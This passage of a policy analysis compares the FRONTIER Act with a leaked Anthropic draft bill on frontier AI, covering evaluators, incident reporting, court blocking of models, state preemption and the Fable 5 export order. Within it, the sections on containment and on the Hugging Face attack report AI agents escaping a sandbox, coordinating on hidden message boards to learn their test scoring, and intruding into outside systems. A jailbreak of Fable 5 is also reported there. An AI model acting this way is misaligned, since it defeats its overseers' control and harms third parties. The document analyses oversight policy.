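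The July clause is much narrower than the June one. Bullock had concluded that the June clause would almost certainly cover a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and California's rule on training data. He expected courts to look at a law's practical effect on development, as the Supreme Court did in the California slaughterhouse case. The Texas and California laws would probably survive the July version, because neither is about disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks.

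However, preemption would cover more companies than the federal duties that replace state law, and it would start sooner. It would protect every company that builds an AI model, including those too small for any of the bill's three tiers, so states could not apply their own disclosure rules on catastrophic risk to those smaller companies. Preemption would also take effect on enactment, because the bill sets no later date, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits. For much of that year, neither the states nor the federal government could enforce a framework requirement.

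The July bill's lack of an expiry date may be the most important change. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the ban, whereas under the July bill they would regain them only if Congress acted. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Trahan later dropped this position, and her revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws.

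### First reactions

In June, most criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already been running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that it did too little to justify preempting the states.

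The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The group objected that the draft did nothing about fraud, algorithmic discrimination or harm to young people's mental health, areas where states had led. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, a phrase McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also quoted in its advice to companies. The White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

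Supporters thought these critics undervalued the role of a federal regulator. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a reader of all 269 pages, called the proposal the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. The policy writer Anton Leicht stressed that the federal government needed to build regulatory capacity. Bullock agreed, arguing that the federal government would probably have to handle a serious AI emergency and that an agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. He also argued that the draft did more than repeat state law. Its duties looked similar on paper, but a federal agency could write detailed rules for audits and frameworks, a power Illinois had not explicitly given any agency. In his view, this would give the whole country a stronger version of the state rules.

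Even so, Bullock thought that the June draft would do more harm than good, because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State legislatures had acted much faster than Congress, and he feared that a framework adequate for 2026 would stay in place while the risks grew. He would accept what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on audits, disclosure and incidents only where it enacts strong federal ones. The July bill came close to this in the subjects it preempted. It did less to address his worry about later laws, because it would indefinitely prevent states from making their own rules in those three areas. However, the Under Secretary's power to tighten the rules gave the federal system some room to adapt.

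The July bill got a better reception. ARI moved from outright opposition to a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for licensing competing evaluators instead of writing one testing method into law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one of the sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, calling the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. His co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the reporting rules by citing that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

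## Evaluators, reporting and security in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both relied on outside evaluators to examine AI developers and warn the Commerce Department of catastrophic risks, but only the Act required them to have a government license.

### Coverage and disclosure

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The Framework is therefore the best guide to which companies the draft would have covered and what it would have required them to publish, although the two texts differed on evaluators.

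The Next Web estimated that the Framework's thresholds would cover four or five companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, put the number in the Act's top tier at roughly five. If the draft kept the Framework's thresholds, it and the FRONTIER Act would have required outside evaluators for much the same companies. The FRONTIER Act also has two lower tiers with lighter duties for smaller developers, while the Framework has none. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and spent $600 million a year on AI research would have to report serious incidents under the FRONTIER Act but would have no duties under the Framework.

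The Framework requires a company's safety framework to name the executive responsible for carrying it out and to explain how the company can change it. The company must publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of the listed risk areas, or one that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second condition matters because a company can make its products more dangerous by loosening a filter, even without making them more capable.

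The six-monthly risk report must describe how the company thinks a catastrophe could happen, compare those scenarios with what its models can do, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from public documents, but they should note what kind of information they removed. Incident reports would go to a government agency, which would share them with other agencies and the national laboratories. Anthropic wanted to exempt incident reports from public records laws, as existing state laws do, so the public would depend mostly on what the companies publish.

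### Registration instead of a license

Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and then periodically examined a company and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim reported that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft set no standards for them to meet. Anthropic had suggested considerably more in June.

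| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft, as reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying as an evaluator | Evaluators certify their independence; government explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Government develops and publishes them | None, and Commerce may not set any |
| Payment | Government or pooled industry money, to keep evaluators independent | The company may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
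| Choice of evaluator | Government could assign highly rated evaluators at random | The company chooses |

Amodei had also written in June that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators. The Framework does give a reason to start with looser rules, which is that a mature independent evaluation ecosystem "does not yet exist" and few organizations have the staff and equipment to test a frontier model. If the government licensed only the best of them, developers might wait years for an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act could cause this delay, since its evaluation duty begins only a year after the first suitable evaluator gets a license. Registering evaluators instead would let evaluations begin sooner. But this is a reason to postpone standards, and the draft ruled them out permanently.

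The payment rule would have stopped a company from offering an evaluator a bonus for a favorable report, but the company could still have hired a different evaluator the next time.

### The 72-hour report

An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. If it saw alarming results in the first week of a two-month assessment, it could wait seven more weeks before the 72 hours began. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the evaluator finds the danger.

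The word "enumerated" further limited the duty to the dangers listed in the draft, which reportedly were biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developers' control. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under this clause, an evaluator apparently would not have had to report finding that a model could guide a novice through making nerve gas. The clause also would not have covered a grave danger that was still a year away.

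These limits matter because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the evaluator a company picked would probably have been the government's only source of information inside that company. Commerce would have needed detailed evidence to persuade a court to block a model, and a periodic evaluator would have seen much less than the embedded evaluators Amodei called for in September.

### Would evaluators compete to be lenient?

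In a post that Hashim quoted, Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had criticized the June discussion draft, predicted that unlicensed auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The argument depends on developers' incentives. The law makes them buy an evaluation, but a thorough one takes up their engineers' time and may find a problem that delays a release. Developers under pressure from rivals will therefore tend to prefer evaluators that ask for less, and stricter evaluators will lose business until they relax their standards or close.

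Credit ratings are a useful test of this argument. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid for the ratings. The legal arrangements are also similar to those in Anthropic's draft. Under a 2006 US law, rating agencies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but neither the SEC nor the states may regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them.

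Some of the evidence supports Bullock. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the agency Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave companies higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

The best-known failure came in mortgage securities. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A bank selling such a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. Banning fees that depend on the result does little to reduce this pressure, because agencies still compete to be hired.

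But evaluators won't necessarily be lenient. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) studied Standard & Poor's entry into the rating of insurance companies, a market that A.M. Best had dominated. Standard & Poor's required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Stronger insurers bought the second rating because it set them apart from weaker companies with the same grade from A.M. Best. An AI developer might likewise choose a strict evaluator if a good report from one helped it win customers or get cheaper insurance.

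The ratings business also gives some reason to doubt that licensing would be enough. The SEC had recognized Moody's and Standard & Poor's since 1975, but that did not keep their ratings strict in the years before the mortgage crisis. Licensing works better if the government keeps checking the license holder's work and can revoke the license, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

AI evaluators would probably be under more pressure than the agencies that rate insurers. The market would have only about five large clients, so an evaluator that lost one could lose a fifth of its income. The evaluators' quality would also be harder to judge. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare the agencies' records, whereas a lenient AI evaluator could go years without a catastrophe exposing its mistakes. So Bullock's prediction seems likely to hold for the market the draft would have created, even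 if "inevitably" is too strong.

Assigning evaluators at random, as the Framework suggested, would remove much of their incentive to please clients. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final law ordered only a study, and the SEC never adopted the system.

After the leak, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep an important role in "standards for independent evaluators", according to the statement Mowshowitz reproduced. This would help in a state like Illinois, which already requires auditors to have demonstrated competence. But it would leave minimum standards to the states that chose to act, and those standards could differ. Anthropic had long said it wanted to avoid such a patchwork.

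### Security, containment and automated research

Hashim thought the draft dealt better than the FRONTIER Act with the security of AI companies, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automating AI research. He called these "meaningful improvements" but thought the draft's weaknesses outweighed them.

The Framework would require a developer to secure its whole development environment, including the computers that train and run its models and the access it gives to partners. The developer would have to describe its security program publicly in general terms and give the government the details on request. It would also have to tell the government what kinds of weaknesses its hired testers had found and how far it had fixed them.

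Two of the Framework's other security proposals address less obvious routes to theft. One is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. The Framework would set up channels for companies to report such attacks to the government and to one another. It would also require evaluators to secure their own access, since they may be testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Self-certification makes the risk of theft through evaluators worse, because a careless evaluator who might miss dangers in a model might also be an easy target for thieves.

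Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer runs or tests it. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks, according to LawAI, the institute where Bullock works. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely, and compromised the platform's systems.

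The Framework handles such a case poorly because it requires a company to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Depending on the details, the company might still have to report the attack under another heading, such as deception of the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no such injury condition. Anthropic's draft probably went further than the Framework here, since Hashim praised how it handled containment failures.

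Automated AI research is harder to regulate because it causes no direct harm. If models mostly design their own successors, dangerous abilities could appear faster than the company can test for them. A definition of catastrophic risk based on deaths and property damage can easily exclude this risk. The Framework therefore lists automated research as a separate risk that companies must test for and report on.

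The draft also addressed automated research, but as reported it did not include it among the risks that could justify blocking a model. A company might therefore have had to disclose that its models were rapidly improving their successors, but the government could not have stopped the company until a biological, cyber or loss-of-control danger was imminent.

### No power to set standards

Hashim also objected that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would have overridden state laws on some of the same subjects, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

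This matters more for AI than for most industries. Hashim noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said full recursive self-improvement might come as early as 2027. An agency needs months to write a rule, but Congress can take years to amend a statute. Tests that were adequate when the law passed could soon miss a new model's most dangerous capabilities.

A lack of standards also makes evaluations less useful from the start. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the LessWrong post on the June discussion draft, compared that draft's evaluations with company audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the Enron accounting scandal. Managers design a company's financial controls, and an auditor reports on whether those controls are sound and work in practice. The post warned that such reviews tend to become box-ticking exercises unless the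 standard sets a minimum, and that the June draft's cost-benefit standard might be too vague to set one. Anthropic's draft would have left evaluators to decide what was safe enough.

The draft did not let regulators update the rules as AI advanced, which Anthropic had already requested twice. It had asked for this when endorsing California's SB 53 a year earlier, and again in the Framework, which said that an agency could use its rulemaking power to keep guidance current. The Framework also called for a yearly government review of which companies the law covered, along with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". There is a case for keeping standards out of officials' hands, because a government hostile to one company could write rules aimed at it. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after the Trump administration had targeted it. But notice periods,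 public comment and court review can all restrain an agency without taking away its power to make rules.

Cimino's statement replied to four main criticisms of the draft, the last of which Mowshowitz headed "Updates". According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the problems other than preemption. But Anthropic promised to revise the draft itself on preemption.

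## When the government could block a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could have stopped a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge to block it. Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Commerce Department had in effect taken the company's newest models off the market with a single letter.

### The threshold

A model had to meet three conditions before a court could block it, according to Stanciuc:

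- The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent.
- It had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It had to come from one of the draft's enumerated risks, namely a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. The same joke could be made about any cut-off. The wording around the numbers would probably have caused more trouble in court than the numbers themselves.

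"Imminent" can describe either the risk or the harm. Suppose a model can already write malware that would shut down a power grid, but nobody seems to be planning an attack. The risk exists today, even though the harm may be years away or never come. The FRONTIER Act defines the word as "present or impending", which favors the government in such a case. Without a similar definition, a judge applying Anthropic's draft could have asked for evidence that an attack was close.

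The reported threshold also set no minimum probability. The judge would have had to decide how likely a billion-dollar disaster had to be, whether one in two or one in a thousand. Commerce could not have settled this by issuing a rule, because the draft did not let it define a safe model.

The $1 billion damage threshold also raises a problem for cyberattacks, because much of their cost is lost business. The NotPetya malware, which halted ports and factories in 2017, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, and a large part of that came from interrupted operations. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law, which counts only property damage or loss. If the draft followed California's definition closely, Commerce would have had to reach $1 billion from property damage or loss alone.

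### What Commerce would have had to prove

Commerce would have petitioned the federal district court in Washington. Hashim reported that the department would have had to make a detailed case for why the model was dangerous, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

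When a company challenges an agency's decision, the court normally asks only whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would review a final order under the FRONTIER Act roughly this way. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have started afresh and weighed the government's experts against the company's. The company would usually have had the better-informed witnesses because it had built the model.

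The "without deference" standard is not very unusual, because a federal agency that sues a company generally has to prove its case like any other plaintiff. The more important choice was to require Commerce to sue, instead of letting it decide first and defend the decision in court later.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, objected that the weighing was one-sided, because the draft directed the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Courts normally consider both. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), someone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor them.

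The threshold was a yes-or-no test that a model would meet whether it might cause $2 billion of damage or kill a million people. The judge would have considered the danger when applying the threshold, which is one reply to Calvin, but would not have had to weigh its scale. The draft then turned the judge's attention to the harm an order would cause. A sensible judge could still have taken the scale of the danger into account, but the developer's lawyers would have argued that Congress had listed the harms it wanted the court to consider.

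Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. No current statute is designed to block such models, but none requires proof that 50 people are at risk. A state attorney general could, in principle, ask a court to stop a model as a public nuisance. The draft would have prevented this by barring states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It also prohibited any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, as Bot Mutiny reported.

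### One model under both procedures

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on 1 March that customers use over the internet, and an outside evaluator begins a two-month assessment the same day. On 7 March the evaluator finds that the model can break into the control systems of a regional power grid without human help, and estimates that an attack would destroy several billion dollars' worth of equipment.

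Anthropic's draft does not require the evaluator to report to Commerce until 72 hours after it completes the assessment. If it finishes on 30 April, the report is due by 3 May. The evaluator may report earlier, but it would be raising an alarm about a client that chose it and pays it. Commerce then has to build its own case. Suppose its staff reproduce the result in three weeks and file a petition on 24 May. The developer would answer that nobody has attempted such an attack, that its filters catch most dangerous requests, and that hospitals and businesses depend on the model. The judge would hear experts from both sides, decide whether the danger is imminent and large enough, and consider the harm an order would cause. An emergency ruling might take days, and a full hearing could take weeks. Nothing in the reported provisions would take the model offline in the meantime.

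Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator can demand records and carry out assessments at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Suppose the evaluator determines on 7 March that a model poses an imminent and catastrophic risk. It has until 10 March to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary decides there is no time to let the developer fix the problem first and issues a provisional order on 12 March, and the model goes offline that day. The developer asks for a hearing on 22 March, the last day allowed, so the Secretary must decide by 21 April. A final order issued that day lasts until 20 July unless the Secretary renews it. The developer can ask a judge to look at the evidence only after the final order, and the judge will uphold the order if it was reasonable.

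If the evaluator was right, the draft would have left the grid exposed for at least ten more weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken evaluation would have cost the developer nearly six weeks of sales before a judge considered the facts.

Neither procedure requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized the FRONTIER Act for this, arguing that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model should not make the first decision.

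### Would the Hugging Face attack have met the threshold?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-known real case for checking how the draft would apply. It began during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Amodei said that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

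The attack did little damage, but OpenAI later admitted to other intrusions. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

The attack would easily have satisfied the condition about the kind of danger, since it was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control. The small amount of damage would not have ruled out an order, because the draft's test was about future harm. But Commerce would have had to show that the same model was about to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

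Its best argument would have been that the agents got into Hugging Face, where many companies download models and software. An intruder could tamper with files there and infect thousands of computers. NotPetya spread in a similar way, through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. OpenAI could have replied that its agents were looking for information about a test and did not try to sabotage anything.

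Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that the internet-wide attack he feared would take more capable agents and was still 6 to 12 months away. That forecast would have hurt the government's case, because a judge who took "imminent" to mean weeks or days would probably have refused the order. So the draft would probably have left the government unable to block a model after the incident that helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down.

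The FRONTIER Act sets the same figures and might not have covered the attack either. But the Secretary could have restricted the model on a preliminary determination and would later have had to show only that the decision was reasonable.

Mowshowitz wrote that the thresholds had always been a compromise between the industry and people worried about AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had changed the balance of power between them. Before the attack, opponents of a lower threshold could dismiss smaller incidents as hypothetical. Cimino partly agreed, saying that the threshold did not excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.

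### What the government did to Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

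After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

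The two sides described the danger differently. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. In Sacks's view, the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called it narrow and minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

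Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

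The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered it at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. Someone who uses a model over the internet also receives only its answers, not the model, so there may have been no export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

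By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also refused harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after the letter. Anthropic had lost its main new product for that whole period without a hearing or a published standard to meet.

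### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also had reason to wonder whether the government was treating it like any other company. In February, the Department of Defense had designated it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense work. The designation came after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

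Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described the designation as still in force in mid-June. When Commerce issued the Fable 5 order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

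Commerce had an outside report of a real flaw and lifted the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw, so these events don't prove that it acted out of spite. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and a company in Anthropic's position could reasonably want a neutral judge.

Commerce would probably have lost the Fable 5 case in court, because weaker models could do the same thing and nothing suggested an imminent billion-dollar loss. But Cimino said the draft's new power "doesn't replace" export controls. The draft banned suspensions only by departments other than Commerce, which had sent the letter. If export controls remained available, Commerce could have sent the same letter again and avoided the court.

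If the ban did cover export controls, Cimino's assurance was wrong and Calvin's objection is stronger. In that case, the draft would have replaced the one power the government had used to force a frontier model off the market with a much harder procedure.

The FRONTIER Act would not fully protect a company from this kind of treatment either. It would prohibit officials from citing imminent catastrophic risk to use other powers against a model. But its provisional orders could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. The Secretary of Commerce would issue them, and the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic the letter in June.

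### The comparison with workplace safety

Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Secretary of Labor petition a federal district court to restrain a workplace danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The court can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, but that order expires after five days.

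The act's history also supports Cimino. Congress considered letting Labor Department officials close dangerous workplaces on their own authority but decided against it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Opponents had worried that officials might abuse such a power, and Anthropic has the same worry about government power over AI.

But the workplace law is much easier for the government to use than the draft would have been.

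| | Workplace law, section 13 | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death or serious physical harm, with no minimum number of people | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the danger | Any condition or practice at work | Three enumerated risks |
| Harm caused by the order | Not listed as something the court must consider | The court must consider it |
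| If officials fail to act | Workers at risk can sue to make the Secretary seek an order | No similar right reported |

Workplace law also relies less on emergency orders than the draft did. Safety inspectors enforce detailed standards with citations and fines, so they can deal with most hazards without going to a judge. The draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for safe models, so the blocking order would have had to deal with slowly growing dangers as well as sudden ones, but the word "imminent" made it unsuitable for the slow ones.

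Chemical law fits Cimino's comparison less well in how it treats costs. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to act against an imminently hazardous chemical. Since 2016, the act has defined such a chemical by its risks alone. Anthropic's draft required the judge to consider the costs of blocking a model.

Other safety laws let officials act without first going to court. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area at once, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei had used as his model in June, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own emergency order on 13 March 2019. Even with that power, the FAA acted only after a second crash had brought the death toll to 346 and many other countries had grounded the plane.

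### Stopping first and arguing later

Mowshowitz rejected the workplace comparison for a different reason. Workplaces and chemicals present "ordinary amounts of danger", he wrote, so the government can weigh the harms against the benefits. A mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, for example if people lost control of the technology. He therefore wanted the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it. He pointed out that even section 13 comes close to this in practice, since a court can issue its first order without notice to the employer.

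When the possible harm is irreversible and very large, blocking a model can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose that wrongly blocking a model costs $2 billion and wrongly leaving it in use costs $100 billion. On average, blocking is cheaper whenever the chance of disaster is above about 2 percent. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the figure drops to about 0.2 percent. Few lawyers would want to bring a case when disaster is that unlikely. Commerce would formally have had to prove only that a risk existed, but a judge could easily have started asking whether disaster was likely.

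How much harm a delay does also depends on the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the letter because the model ran on servers it controlled. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no court can recall them. An agent that escapes and copies itself would raise the same problem. In those cases, an order issued after a few weeks of hearings may be useless.

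Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He thought courts should apply a "meaningful standard", but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. Other critics of the Fable 5 order shared his concern, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, neither of them an ally of Anthropic on regulation. They warned that arbitrary and unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quoted them comparing the government's power to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab.

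Mowshowitz called the government's handling of Fable 5 terrible and thought it had permanently damaged trust in American technology. But he argued that since the government could already take a model down without warning, a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement. He suspected Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

He was especially concerned about officials who abuse threats, but a court can do little about a threat. By Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before it issued any order. A company that gave in then would never go before a judge, whichever bill became law. Kessler seemed to understand the value of the threat. When a congressman asked him in July how the government could make the next AI company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

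A high threshold would have given companies some protection, because officials could not credibly threaten an order that a court was sure to refuse. But it would have protected a reckless company as much as one the government was bullying. A short emergency order would address recklessness and bullying separately. Commerce could take a model offline for a few days, and the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June Framework had listed a temporary order as an option for emergencies. Under the five-day limit from workplace law, a mistaken order would have kept Fable 5 offline for about a quarter as long as it actually was.

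## Which state laws the draft would have overridden

One clause of Anthropic's draft, which the company later agreed to rewrite, would have limited what both states and federal agencies could do. It would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, Stanciuc reported. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said states would also have kept their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue for damages.

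### Effects in California, New York and Illinois

Hashim named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would have preempted. Only California's was in force when the draft leaked, and companies were still preparing to follow the other two. The table shows how the reported clause would have applied to the main duties in the three laws.

| State duty | Where it applies | Likely effect of the draft |
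|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | All three states | Ends |
| Report serious incidents to the state | All three states | Ends |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Never starts, if Congress acts before then |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of models | California | Unclear |
| Follow the published safety framework | All three states | Unclear |
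| Protect employees who report dangers | California | Continues |

Large developers send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state exempts them from its public records law, so a clause limited to *public* disclosure might not cover them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person".

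The duty to follow a published framework is harder to classify. A state could argue that it governs a company's conduct, while the draft overrode only disclosure rules. A developer would reply that the duty makes no sense without the disclosure rule it belongs to. Cimino said the draft's language favored state powers wherever it was ambiguous, which could have decided such a case. Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress does not mean to override state law, but in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. An explicit instruction from Congress to resolve ambiguity in the states' favor would have given them back the benefit of that presumption.

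Anthropic's draft would have taken away one way for New York to strengthen its RAISE Act. Bullock noted that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. The draft would have barred rules on most of the subjects that power covers. Illinois's SB 315 yields only to a federal law that requires equivalent audits, but the draft would have overridden the state's audit requirement whether or not the federal law met that condition.

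### The bar on suspending a model

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act preempted much the same laws on the three main subjects. But according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft, unlike the Act, had language to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

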